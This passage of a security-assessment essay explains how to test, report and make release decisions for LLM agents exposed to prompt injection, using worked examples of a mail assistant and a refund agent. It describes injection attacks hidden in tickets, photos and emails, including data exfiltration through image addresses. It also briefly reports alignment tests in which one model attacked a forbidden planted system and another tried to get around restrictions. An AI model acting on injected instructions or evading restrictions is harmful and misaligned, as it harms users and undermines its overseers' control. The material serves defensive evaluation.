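A more basic difficulty is that the two judgements are not independent. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff, illustrates this with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly report moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but not low confidence that it will almost certainly invade, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

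The same applies to a short security test. If testers spent one afternoon on the mail assistant and no attack succeeded, the team should report that. Any estimate of the chance of a break-in should already reflect how little testing they did, so the team can't call a break-in "very unlikely" and then add "low confidence" as a precaution.

Stating confidence adds information even when the probability estimate is right. Suppose the team estimates that each of two assistants has a 50% chance of being compromised by a skilled attacker within a month. The first has been tested at length without a clear result, while hardly anyone has tested the second. Another day of testing would barely change the first estimate but could change the second a great deal.

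The National Intelligence University paper, which the US government released in 2024 using information from 2019, also describes how confidence levels worked in practice. A 2007 version of the standard required confidence levels but didn't define them. Agencies disagreed about the criteria, senior readers were confused, and analysts seemed to use "moderate" for most products. The 2015 version still doesn't define high, moderate or low. A security team can partly avoid this problem by saying what kept its confidence from being higher, since "moderate, because nobody attacked the agent's memory" is useful even to a reader who would have called it low.

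### Naming the attacker that a product resisted

The Common Criteria methodology instead rates how capable an attacker would have to be. Evaluators give each successful attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it required. The table shows scores for F-14, assuming it took three days to find, and for a hypothetical attack on the mail assistant.

| Factor | F-14 | Attack on the mail assistant |
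|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out | Three days: 1 | Four weeks: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Documents shared in confidence: 3 |
| Access to the product | Less than a month: 4 | Less than a month: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 8 | 21 |
| Attack potential needed | Basic | High |

Totals up to 9 count as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and higher totals as Beyond High. The easiest successful attack determines the result. If nobody found an easier attack on the mail assistant than this one, the assistant resists Moderate attackers but not High ones. A developer who claimed resistance to High attackers would fail the evaluation because of that attack. With F-14 open, the shop couldn't claim resistance even to Basic attackers.

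This usefully replaces "secure" with a claim about a particular kind of attacker, but the points are rough. The Common Criteria methodology acknowledges that the points are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for different technologies. Like CVSS, they also leave out how often an attack works, although an evaluator may cite an attack's reliance on luck to justify a different rating. Two weaknesses that each need a strong attacker may also be much easier to exploit together.

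The rating gives little information about attackers above the chosen level. The certification body at FMV, Sweden's defence procurement agency, explains that an evaluation against Basic attackers doesn't consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. Automated attackers are also difficult to rate, because the evaluator has to decide whether the expertise belongs to the attacker or the tool. If somebody publishes the tool and the confidential documents behind the 21-point attack, a beginner might repeat it in an hour, and the score could fall to 1.

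### Counting the doubts that remain

Safety engineers often present their evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects the evidence to a claim about a system. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) proposes judging such a case by the reasons for doubt it has removed. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who thought a hypothesis gains support as people eliminate reasons to reject it.

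A reason for doubt is called a defeater, and defeaters can be divided into three kinds. Suppose a shop claims that no outsider can obtain another customer's data through its agent, and its evidence is a week of failed attacks on the agent's restricted lookup tool.

- A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim directly. For example, somebody may have obtained another customer's address last month.
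- An *undercutting* defeater leaves the evidence intact but breaks its link to the claim. The attacks on the lookup tool may all have failed while a separate order-search tool, which nobody attacked, returns the same addresses.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence itself. Some of the "failed" attacks may have succeeded, because the checker read the text of each reply but never opened its attachments.

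Assessors list the defeaters, investigate each one and record which they have eliminated. If the shop lists ten and eliminates seven, its confidence is seven out of ten. Each remaining defeater also gives the shop a task, such as attacking the order-search tool.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) recommends keeping defeaters, or doubts about the assurance case, in the case itself, along with the argument that confirmed or refuted them. A later assessor can then see why the team dismissed a doubt, and reopen it if the reason no longer holds.

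Counting the doubts removed gives every doubt equal weight, even when some are much more serious. "Nobody tried tickets in Welsh" and "the testers attacked the wrong version" each count as one, but the second could invalidate every result. The shop could reach nine out of ten by removing nine trivial doubts and leaving the fatal one. It could also raise the fraction by splitting an easy doubt into three and removing all of them. A team that looks harder for problems can get a worse score, since removing 17 of 20 doubts gives a lower fraction than removing three of three.

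The reply is that the count is only a ranking. Philosophers who developed this kind of measure didn't intend people to add or average the numbers. When the shop removes an eighth doubt from the same list of ten, it can reasonably conclude that it has made progress, but not that its agent deserves more confidence than another company's agent with seven out of ten. I think this reply justifies the list more than the number, because a reader who sees the remaining doubts can judge how serious they are and hardly needs the fraction.

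Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can complete the list either, because people may use a system in ways its designers never imagined. They also describe earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, who showed that a second argument for a claim can lower confidence if it casts doubt on the first. This could happen to the shop if a second team found no leaks but noticed that the first team's checker had ignored attachments.

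### Claimed protection and tested protection

A company that buys an agent may have to judge it mainly from the vendor's description. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) reviewed 100 agents and gave each one credits for defences such as input filters, isolation and approval steps. Public evidence supported only 17% of those credits.

Press coverage described the other 83% of the defences as lacking independent verification. Neelou explained in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* that "independent verification" means evidence from public sources, as opposed to confidential vendor documents. A vendor may have tested a defence thoroughly and kept the results private, so the figure doesn't show that 83% fail.

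At most 17% of the credits, and probably fewer, are backed by a published attack test, because public evidence includes open-source code as well as published attack research, and a compliance certificate can serve as supporting evidence. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes the scoring method. An automated system collects public documents and calculates the scores, then people review flagged results and approve the final set. The reviewers didn't attack the agents themselves.

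Certificates are particularly poor evidence of an agent's security. Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a vendor's certificates and its agent's defences, except in monitoring. They also found controls that detect an attack without blocking it. A buyer should therefore ask which attacks a safeguard stopped and who carried them out, and should check that the vendor tested the settings the buyer will use.

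Adversa AI advises buyers to "Read a clean record as unexamined, not safe", because researchers find more vulnerabilities in the agents they study most. Its own scoring doesn't fully avoid this problem. Adversa AI says that a published vulnerability raises an agent's exposure score, while an agent that nobody has studied gets no such penalty, so if two agents were identical, the less studied one would look less exposed.

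OpenAI gives a better example of reporting a clean result. On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added to its change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is about alignment tests, which check whether the model itself breaks rules, but it applies equally to failed attacks.

One of those tests gave the model extremely hard hacking puzzles and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system, which it was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI notes that the test provides limited evidence about other tasks because it covered only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges, and refers readers to broader tests that did find failures. In a separate test, Astra tried to get around a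 warning or restriction in 19% of runs, so the 0% result alone would have been misleading.

### Rewriting "tested and secure"

Suppose two outside testers have now spent three weeks attacking the shop's repaired agent. A useful statement of the result could borrow from all three methods by describing the attacker, separating likelihood from confidence and listing the doubts that remain:

> From 16 November to 4 December 2026, two outside testers attacked the support agent in its release configuration: Model X (version of 4 November), system prompt revision 31, lookup tool 2.5 restricted to the verified sender's records, empty memory, and the incoming-mail filter on. The testers had read the system prompt and knew about the repairs. They made 50 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, rewriting the ticket after each failure, and never obtained another customer's data. Finding F-09 is still open: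 in 17 of 60 runs, the model followed an instruction hidden in a ticket and requested another customer's record, but the lookup tool blocked the request. A similar team would be unlikely (a 20% to 45% chance) to obtain another customer's data in three more weeks. Confidence in that judgement is moderate. The testers were independent, and the checker caught all 40 leaks used to test it, but nobody hid instructions in images or tried to plant them in the agent's memory. A successful attack by either route would overturn the judgement. A new model version, or a new tool that can read customer data, would require fresh tests.

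The 20% to 45% range is a judgement that the shop should be able to defend. If every attack success rate had seemed equally likely before the test, 40 clean scenarios would leave about a 49% chance of at least one successful attack in 40 more. The shop's estimate is lower because the restriction on the lookup tool works whatever the model produces. Anyone who doubts that the tool verifies senders properly should put the chance higher, and the statement includes enough detail for them to make that argument.

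If managers want a single line, the shop could write "No customer data obtained in 2,000 attempts by two informed outsiders; F-09 open; images and memory untested." This fits on a slide and includes the gaps that "tested and secure" would omit.

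## From open findings to a release decision

The shop now has a detailed statement about its support agent. One finding is open, two routes of attack are untested, and someone still has to decide what to do with the agent.

The people deciding could release the agent as it is, or release it with fewer permissions or to fewer users to limit what an attacker can gain. They could delay, which makes sense when specific work, such as testing a new repair against attacks, might change the decision. Without such work, a delay tends to become an unacknowledged refusal, or a release once people tire of waiting. They could also refuse to release the agent if no repair or limit would make the remaining harm acceptable.

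Teams will decide more consistently if they choose a rule before the test results arrive. They might require that the agent has no known exploitable vulnerability, require that no open finding exceeds a severity limit, or let a named person accept the remaining risk case by case. The choice of rule matters most when engineers can reduce a weakness but not remove it, which is common with agents. For example, the mail team might retrain its model and add a filter, but a hidden instruction could still make the assistant forward confidential mail in 1% of attempts, down from 30%.

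### No known exploitable vulnerability

The strictest rule will apply to many products sold in the EU from 11 December 2027. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will then require manufacturers to put products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", on the basis of a risk assessment and where the requirement applies. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it "under practical operational conditions". Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

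Whether the Act covers an agent depends on how the agent reaches its users. The Act covers software that a company supplies to users, and any remote processing that the software needs and the company is responsible for. If people install the mail assistant as a phone app, the Act covers both the app and the company's servers behind it. The European Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026, and according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software that runs remotely for users to access generally falls outside the Act. The same assistant offered only through a website would probably fall outside the Act, as would the shop's support agent, which the shop runs itself and doesn't supply to anyone. A separate EU directive applies to cloud services from medium-sized and larger providers. The Act lists browsers as "important products", which face stricter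 checks, so an AI browser such as Comet would probably face them too.

The rule is hard to reconcile with what security specialists expect of prompt injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects some risk from it to remain in any system built on a language model. If a model's tendency to obey injected text counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, no manufacturer could legally sell an agent that reads strangers' messages.

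European Commission staff read the requirement less strictly. Their *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), which aren't binding, explain that a product doesn't have to be free of all vulnerabilities. Whether a vulnerability is exploitable depends on factors such as the access an attacker needs and the controls already in place. In one example from the FAQs, an attacker could bypass a smartphone's password check only by tampering with the hardware, for instance by using a laser to cause a glitch. The manufacturer may conclude that nobody could reasonably do this in practice.

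On this reading, an injection's importance depends on what it can achieve in the finished product. If a mail server rule prevents the assistant from writing to anyone outside the user's contacts, an instruction to forward mail to a stranger isn't exploitable, even though the model still follows it. Without such a rule, the attack that works 1% of the time is harder to excuse, because the Act's definition doesn't mention success rates and an attacker can resend an email with almost no effort. The mail team would probably have to remove a permission rather than argue that 1% is low.

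The July guidance supports this. Orrick reports that if the available measures can't adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functionality or intended purpose. Manufacturers also can't base the threshold on their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

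A rule about known vulnerabilities also favors teams that hardly test their agents, because they will know of very few. The Act counters this by requiring a risk assessment before sale and regular security tests afterwards. A company that adopts the same rule internally should also set a minimum amount of testing.

A weakness found a week before launch blocks the sale. If someone finds it a week after launch, the manufacturer has to deal with it without delay, but according to the European Commission's FAQs, it can use a remedy other than a patch, such as telling users how to disable the affected feature. The difference is reasonable because people already have the product, but it gives a team with a launch date a reason to postpone difficult tests.

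### No open finding above a severity limit

A team could instead block any release that has an open finding rated High or Critical. This rule is easy to automate, and it doesn't delay a launch over minor findings, such as an agent revealing part of its system prompt.

CVSS scores ignore how often an attack succeeds, so if the team uses them, cutting the success rate from 30% to 1% still leaves the mail assistant blocked from release. The team can lower the score by reducing the harm a successful attack does, for example by restricting who the assistant can write to. Reducing the harm is usually the better repair.

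The rule can also miss weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) argues that CVSS suits ordinary security vulnerabilities but is not enough to judge the harm an agent could do to users, because a weakness in one component can cause harm at the level of the whole system. Suppose an agent follows instructions in shared documents and can load images from any website, and the team rates each weakness Medium. Anyone who shares a document with the user could then instruct the agent to load an image from their own website with the user's private data in the image address. Neither finding exceeds the limit, so the team has to record the combination as a separate finding.

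A fixed limit also puts pressure on whoever assigns the scores. One judgement about safeguards can move a finding from Critical to Medium on OWASP's scale, as F-14 showed. Someone outside the product team should make that judgement when the launch depends on it.

### Acceptance by a named owner

US federal agencies can allow a system to operate with known weaknesses. A senior official first reviews the system's security plan, the results of an independent or internal assessment, and a plan of action and milestones. This plan lists the open weaknesses, what the agency will do about each, the resources it needs and when it expects to finish. The official can then authorise the system, authorise it with conditions or refuse. By authorising it, the official explicitly accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf.

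This process can handle a weakness that engineers have reduced but not removed. The mail team could report that the attack now works 1% of the time, describe the worst outcome, and ask the owner to accept the remaining risk. The plan should give completion dates only for work that the team can finish, such as restricting recipients, because nobody knows how to keep a promise like "Fix prompt injection by March." It should list the remaining risk separately, with a date for the owner to reconsider it.

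The release decision depends heavily on who signs it. A product manager whose bonus is tied to the launch is a poor choice. The signer needs the authority to refuse and should be accountable for any losses.

Even a good owner can't reasonably accept every risk. A shop can choose to gamble £5,000 of its own money, but a mail assistant that leaks a user's correspondence harms someone who had no part in the decision. This is a good reason for the EU's rule not to allow for a manufacturer's own risk tolerance.

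### The ProofAgent Index

A company might prefer to combine all its evidence into one score. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, July 2026) proposes one such score, the ProofAgent Index. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which makes the index and the software that calculates it.

The index combines four scores from 0 to 100:

- *Evaluation (E)* measures how the agent behaved in tests, including adversarial ones.
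- *Context (Q)* measures the quality of its instructions, tool descriptions, reference material and guardrails.
- *Compliance (C)* measures the evidence that it meets the applicable rules.
- *Governance (G)* covers ownership, approval, monitoring and the ability to undo a release.

The software combines them with a weighted geometric mean. It raises each score to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and takes the root given by the sum of the weights. With the default equal weights, this is the fourth root of the product:

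Raw score = (*E* × *Q* × *C* × *G*)^(1/4)

In the published tests, an agent needed a score of at least 65 to be "ready with caveats" and 85 to be "ready". Certain defects, called hard blocks, cap the final score at 64, so an agent with one cannot get either verdict, however high its raw score. They include a critical safety failure, a breach of the limits on tool use, and missing evidence for a mandatory rule.

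A geometric mean penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does, but it can still hide a fatal defect, as two imaginary agents show.

| Imaginary agent | E | Q | C | G | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Final score with a hard block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has almost no monitoring and no way to undo a release | 95 | 95 | 95 | 25 | 77.5 | 68.0 | 64 |
| Pays strangers when a hidden instruction tells it to | 90 | 90 | 85 | 85 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 64 |

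Without a hard block, the first agent would be rated ready with caveats despite its very poor governance score. The second would be rated fully ready, because averaging hides its defect in the Evaluation score, which covers six qualities, including task success and resistance to manipulation. If the software simply averaged the six, an agent with 98 on five and 50 on resistance to manipulation would get 90. The geometric mean would then be calculated from that 90, so it couldn't show that one quality had scored 50.

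The cap prevents this by overriding the average, but only if a person or the software identifies the defect as a hard block. The final score also stops changing while a block is in place, so the software shows the raw score beside it, along with the finding that caused the block. Engineers can then see whether their other repairs are helping.

Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations, covering every combination of two fields (healthcare and finance), three models of different strengths, and two set-ups. One set-up had weak instructions and few guardrails, and the other had much fuller instructions and guardrails. The software calculated each configuration's index from 25 test turns, then gave the configuration a 10-turn exam with different traps. Eight of the 12 failed the exam.

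The paper reports an AUC of 0.98, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failing configuration has a lower index than a randomly chosen passing one, with ties counting as half. Of the 32 pairs, the index ranked 31 correctly and tied on one.

That support is weaker than it sounds. All six configurations with the weak set-up failed, so most of the pairs the index got right reflected a contrast built into the experiment. The same software set the traps for both the index and the exam, so the result doesn't show how well the index predicts real attackers' success. Two of the eight failing configurations scored 69.95 and 80.00 with no hard block, so a team relying on the index would have judged them ready with caveats.

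In the paper's table of results, the failing configurations had Evaluation scores between 2 and about 52, and the passing ones between 96 and 99. Evaluation alone therefore ranks every passing configuration above every failing one, for an AUC of 1.00, which is better than the full index. This contradicts the AUC of 0.80 that the paper reports for Evaluation alone and uses to argue that the other scores add useful information.

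The study doesn't test the cap either. According to the paper, the cap raised the AUC from 0.97 to 0.98, but all six blocked configurations already had raw scores below 57, so the cap never changed a score. The case for the cap rests on arithmetic like that in the table of imaginary agents. A team could get the same protection from a list of blocking conditions, without the index.

### Six findings in a refund agent

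Suppose the shop builds a second agent to handle refunds. About 200 customers email each day to ask for a refund. The agent reads each email and any photos, checks the order and pays the refund. Of these requests, 160 are for £50 or less and average £25. The largest orders cost £2,000. Testing has produced six findings.

| Finding | Status | Attack success rate | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
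| R-1: a message posing as a staff note gets a refund that breaks the shop's rules | Reduced | 30% before retraining, 2% after | £2,000 per order |
| R-2: the agent sends a refund to a bank account named in the email | Ruled out by design | None: the payment system refunds only the original card | None known |
| R-3: text hidden in a photo triggers a refund | Blocked by a safeguard | 0 of 1,000 attempts by an adaptive attacker who knew about the filter | £2,000 per order if the filter fails |
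| R-4: two requests sent at once get the same order refunded twice | Not retested | 40% before the repair | An extra £2,000 per order |
| R-5: the agent attaches another customer's invoice to its reply | Reproduced | 20% | Invoices of all 80,000 customers |
| R-6: the agent reveals the shop's refund rules | Reproduced | 90% | Fraudsters learn how to word a claim |

The shop shouldn't release this version, because R-5 alone would let a stranger collect other people's names, addresses and purchases. The agent can pay refunds without sending invoices, so the shop removes the invoice tool and tells customers to download invoices from their accounts. Testers confirm that the agent has no other way to reach an invoice, and R-5 becomes "ruled out by design".

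R-4 justifies a short delay. The engineers have changed the payment system to reject a second refund for the same order, but nobody has tried to get around the change. A tester spends two days sending thousands of pairs of simultaneous requests directly to the payment system. None produces a double refund, so the shop closes R-4.

The shop has no comparable repair for R-1. Suppose a customer buys a £2,000 camera and sends 50 hostile emails asking for a refund. If each email has an independent 2% chance of success, the customer has a 64% chance of getting the money back and keeping the camera. The shop therefore sets the payment system to let the agent refund up to £50 alone and to require staff approval for anything larger.

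Approving the 40 larger requests takes staff 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, at five minutes each. Approving all 200 would take almost 17 hours, so the agent would save little work. Staff also need to see the order and payment records as well as the agent's summary, because an attacker who controls the agent could make it write a misleading one.

An attacker with many small orders could still collect £50 repeatedly, so the shop needs a daily limit as well. Ordinary small refunds come to about £4,000 a day, so the limit would have to be around £6,000 to leave room for busy days. An attacker who found a working email on a Friday could then take up to £18,000 before staff returned on Monday.

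A small first release allows a much lower limit. If the shop offers the agent to a random 5% of its customers for four weeks, ordinary small refunds come to about £200 a day, so a £300 daily limit is enough. The most the shop could lose through refunds without staff approval is £8,400 (28 × £300), even if every attack works and nobody notices. This maximum would still hold if the testers had missed a much better attack, because it isn't calculated from an attack success rate. It relies on the payment system enforcing the limit, which testers can check directly. An attacker could also use up the day's limit and leave real customers waiting for staff, but the shop can tolerate that for a month.

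The small release would not have solved R-5, because the invoice tool would still have had access to the records of all 80,000 customers, even though only 4,000 of them could have used the agent.

R-6 remains open, and the shop can accept it. Its refund rules should work even if customers know them.

Suppose the shop rates each finding by its worst outcome, with R-1, R-4 and R-5 High and R-6 Low. The three rules then give these results:

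| Rule | Agent as tested | Agent with the repairs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerability | Blocked by R-1, R-5 and R-6, with R-4 unresolved | Still blocked, because R-1 can get an improper refund of up to £50 and R-6 still works |
| No open finding rated High or above | Blocked by R-1, R-4 and R-5 | Released, because the £50 limit lowers R-1 to Medium |
| Acceptance by a named owner | Refused because of R-5 | Released to 5% of customers for four weeks |

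Human approval of every refund would deal with R-1 under the strictest rule, provided that staff reliably caught improper requests. But it would also remove most of the reason for having the agent. The shop chooses the third rule, and the record of its decision might read:

> The refund agent may serve a random 5% of customers from 11 January to 7 February 2027, without the invoice tool. The payment system allows one refund per order and limits the agent to £50 per refund and £300 a day. Staff must approve anything larger. R-1 and R-6 remain open. The head of customer service accepts a possible loss of £8,400 from the refund budget. Serving more customers or raising either limit requires a new decision.

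The four weeks will show how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes and whether staff can keep up with approvals. If no attacks arrive, they will reveal little about its security, because attackers may not have noticed the agent yet. A month without attacks therefore doesn't by itself justify raising the daily limit to £6,000.

A manufacturer covered by the Cyber Resilience Act has less freedom to run such a trial. The Act allows companies to supply unfinished software that doesn't comply, but only for a limited testing period and with a visible notice, so a company couldn't keep selling an agent indefinitely by calling it a beta.

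### Whether strict gates block too much

Strict gates can block a useful agent because of an attack that may never happen. While the agent is blocked, staff spend more than 13 hours a day on the 160 small refunds. At £15 an hour, that costs the shop £200 a day, and customers wait longer for their money.

Employees can be fooled too, and if the false claims they accept already cost the shop £100 a day, it would be unfair to reject the agent for losing the same amount. Strict gates also tend to become stricter, as we would expect from Herley's argument about unfalsifiable security claims.

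These are good reasons to compare the agent with the current process rather than with perfection, but weaker reasons to dismiss an attack as improbable. A message that reliably fools the agent will probably work again the next time someone sends it, whereas an email that fools one employee may not fool another. With a £6,000 daily limit and savings of £200 a day, the loss would equal a month's savings if attackers took the full amount on just one day.

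A strict gate also rarely has to block the whole agent. The shop removed the invoice tool and had staff handle large refunds, but in a full release the agent could still handle 160 of the 200 daily requests. The shop gives up only the functions it removed, which are worth much less than the whole agent.

The objection is strongest when the possible loss is small, reversible and falls on the company. Blocking the refund agent over R-6 would protect almost nothing, and the head of customer service can reasonably weigh R-1 against the refund budget. But R-5 should block the release even if the testers had succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, because the shop can't retrieve leaked invoices and its customers never agreed to the risk.

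## When an assessment stops being valid

The shop's statement about its support agent covers one version of Model X with revision 31 of the system prompt, as tested by two people who finished on 4 December 2026. If the vendor releases a new model version in January and the shop switches to it for faster replies, the statement will still be true of the old agent, but customers will be emailing a new one that it doesn't cover.

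An assessment covers one configuration of the agent against the attackers of one period. It can go out of date when the agent changes, and even when it doesn't, because attackers keep learning. The shop therefore needs to know which events make the assessment invalid and which tests would restore it.

### What each change can reopen

How much to retest after a model change depends on why each finding was closed. F-14 was closed because the lookup tool returns only the verified sender's records, whatever the model produces, so checking the tool directly and running a few complete attacks is enough to keep it closed. A finding that was closed because a filter blocked every attack needs the whole closure test again.

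A new model version can invalidate any finding that depends on the model's behaviour, including findings that rely on a safeguard around the model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a browser test of two models with the safeguards it was then using in its products. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.5% against the newer Claude Mythos 5. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded slightly less often against the newer model (29.7% versus 31.5%). A team that upgraded the model and kept the same safeguards could therefore have made its agent much easier to attack. After Anthropic updated the safeguards, the rate for Mythos 5 fell to 0%. After a model change, a team should replay its saved attacks, test the new version against an adaptive attacker, and repeat the ordinary tasks.

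When an agent's instructions change, it needs the same replays and ordinary tasks, because one added sentence can make it less cautious. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a defence may also weaken when new documents enter the index the agent searches, and recommends testing index updates for planted text and permission errors.

When an agent gets a new tool, existing injections can trigger a new action, and the tool's output can carry injections of its own. The mail assistant had five entry points and four forbidden outcomes, or 20 combinations. A tool that adds one of each brings the total to 30, so the testers have ten new combinations to attack.

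Permissions are easy to retest and easy to change by accident. If an engineer widens the lookup tool's access so that customers can ask about presents other people ordered, F-14 may reopen immediately. The direct check of the tool should run after every update.

When somebody loosens or replaces a filter, every finding that relied on it becomes "not retested" until an adaptive attacker has attacked the new version. The ordinary tasks also need rerunning.

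An assessment can become outdated when attacks improve, even if the agent hasn't changed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists a newly documented attack campaign and the release of a much more capable model among the events that should prompt a reassessment. It argues that reassessing only on a fixed schedule is too slow when conditions change quickly and wasteful when they don't. When a new attack appears, the team should test the current agent against it and variants of it.

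Automated attackers change too, and *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) recommends recording their versions and prompts alongside those of the agent. Without these records, a worse score could come from a change in either the attacker or the agent. Running the old attacker on the new agent, and the new attacker on the old agent, helps to separate the two effects.

Some teams will want software to decide whether a change has passed. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, suggests rerunning security tests on every change and, as an example, failing a change if the success rate of any type of attack rises by more than 2 percentage points. That limit is too loose for attacks that rarely succeed. The mail assistant in the earlier example reads 3,650 hostile messages a year. If a change raised the success rate from 0.1% to 2%, it would pass, but the expected number of successful attacks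 would go from about 4 a year to 73. A maximum success rate, chosen before the test, would work better.

Rerunning every test after every change would take too much of the testers' time. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register that lists the components each test result depends on and how strongly. The size of a change then determines what happens to the result.

| How much the result depends on the component | Small change | Moderate change | Major change |
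|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review the result | Rerun the test | Discard the result |
| Moderately | Do nothing | Review the result | Rerun the test |
| Slightly | Do nothing | Do nothing | Review the result |

Srivastava offers these as default values, and nobody has tested the method in practice. The table also doesn't account for small changes that add up. A team that rewords its system prompt every week could require a full retest after, say, ten edits.

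A register like this works only if it lists the right components. If a result's entry includes the model but omits the software that chooses which model answers, the result will look unaffected when that software changes.

### Testing what customers actually get

Claude Fable 5.1 comes with a safety classifier that looks for requests that might involve hacking. In Anthropic's products, the classifier can pass these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. This keeps people from misusing the newer model's hacking skills, but the older model is easier to hijack through prompt injection.

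The effect was large in the coding test with Gray Swan's older automated attacker. Anthropic reports that the older fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall attack success rate of 9.26% for Fable 5.1 therefore almost entirely measures Opus 4.8.

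A test of the new model alone would have missed this, as Anthropic's June results for the previous generation show. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5, without the classifier, and attacks succeeded in 0.45% of attempts and 8 of 40 scenarios. It had left the classifier out to measure the model's own behaviour, and described the classifier and fallback as "an additional layer of protection". When the September test included them, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 9.70% of attempts and 31 scenarios, and Opus 4.8 had answered 99% of the requests.

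Anthropic already knew in June that the same attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 about 7% of the time. It didn't know what share of requests the older model would answer, which only a test of the complete system could measure. The 95% share comes from coding scenarios full of attacks, so it doesn't establish the share of ordinary coding requests that Opus 4.8 answers.

Even if the 369 requests were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 0.8%. They also aren't a random sample, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and those may have included the most effective attacks. The 0.45% for Mythos 5 is supporting evidence that the newer models are more resistant.

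Testing with the classifier on doesn't reveal the problem if the attacks are too weak. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time when a fallback model answered and 0.07% of the time when Fable 5.1 did, so a team that relied on that benchmark would have concluded that the fallback was harmless.

The difference appeared again in a browser test without protections against prompt injection. About 16% of attempts involved a fallback, but they accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of attempts with a fallback and 0.9% of the others. Part of the gap may exist because Anthropic developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, the fallback model's predecessor. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on.

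What happens to a request can also depend on how the customer reaches the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's apps passed flagged requests for Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, while its API refused them unless the customer had enabled a fallback. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers who read only the answers couldn't tell which model had written them.

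After a routing change, a team should rerun its attacks through the route its customers use and log which model answers each request. It should report a success rate for each model as well as the overall rate, and give an adaptive attacker time to work on any fallback model that answers often. A sudden change in the share of production requests each model answers is also a reason to retest.

A changed default is a simpler way to end up testing the wrong configuration. It left thinking on in Gray Swan's runs labelled "without thinking". In July, Anthropic published an attack success rate of 0.39% under that label for Claude Opus 5 operating a screen. In September, with thinking actually off, the rate was 3.57%.

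The September runs also included the fallback, but that probably explains little of this increase, because the rate with thinking on was only 0.18% under the same conditions. In coding, the rate with thinking off rose from 0.41% to 3.61%. The fallback probably explains much more of that rise, since the rate with thinking on also rose, from 0.56% to 2.68%.

A customer who had turned thinking off to save money would have been relying on results for a setting they weren't using. Testers can avoid this by setting every option explicitly and checking the logs to see what ran. They should also retest when a default changes, because the change can alter a live agent that nobody has edited.

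### What evidence after release adds

A small first release lets the shop find out whether its staff would notice an attack. Testers can stage harmless leaks of made-up data and count how many the staff report. In Srivastava's hypothetical example, a team passes all ten drills, which is still consistent with a true success rate as low as 69%.

Logs of blocked attacks show what real attackers are trying. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) recommends adding attacks found after release to the test set to keep it current. However, a filter logs only the attacks it recognises, so a quiet week could mean that attackers have given up or that they have found wording the filter misses. The log from the shop's lookup tool is a better signal because the tool blocks every request for another customer's record, however the ticket was worded. Each blocked request is a case where the model may have obeyed a hostile instruction.

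A continuing bounty keeps outsiders attacking whatever version is live, including one that changed without the team noticing. But the bounty may not be ready in time for the release decision. Anthropic was still setting up the live bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card in July.

Incident reports can reveal attacks that every test missed, but an absence of reports is weak evidence when detection is poor. If an agent leaks data five times in a month and staff have a 10% chance of noticing each leak, they have a 59% chance of noticing none. If staff detect no incidents, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of successful attacks is about 3 ÷ *d*, where *d* is the share of successful attacks they would detect. The bound is 3 if they would detect every attack and 30 if they would detect a tenth. If nobody monitors a route, the absence of reports sets no upper bound on successful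 attacks through it.

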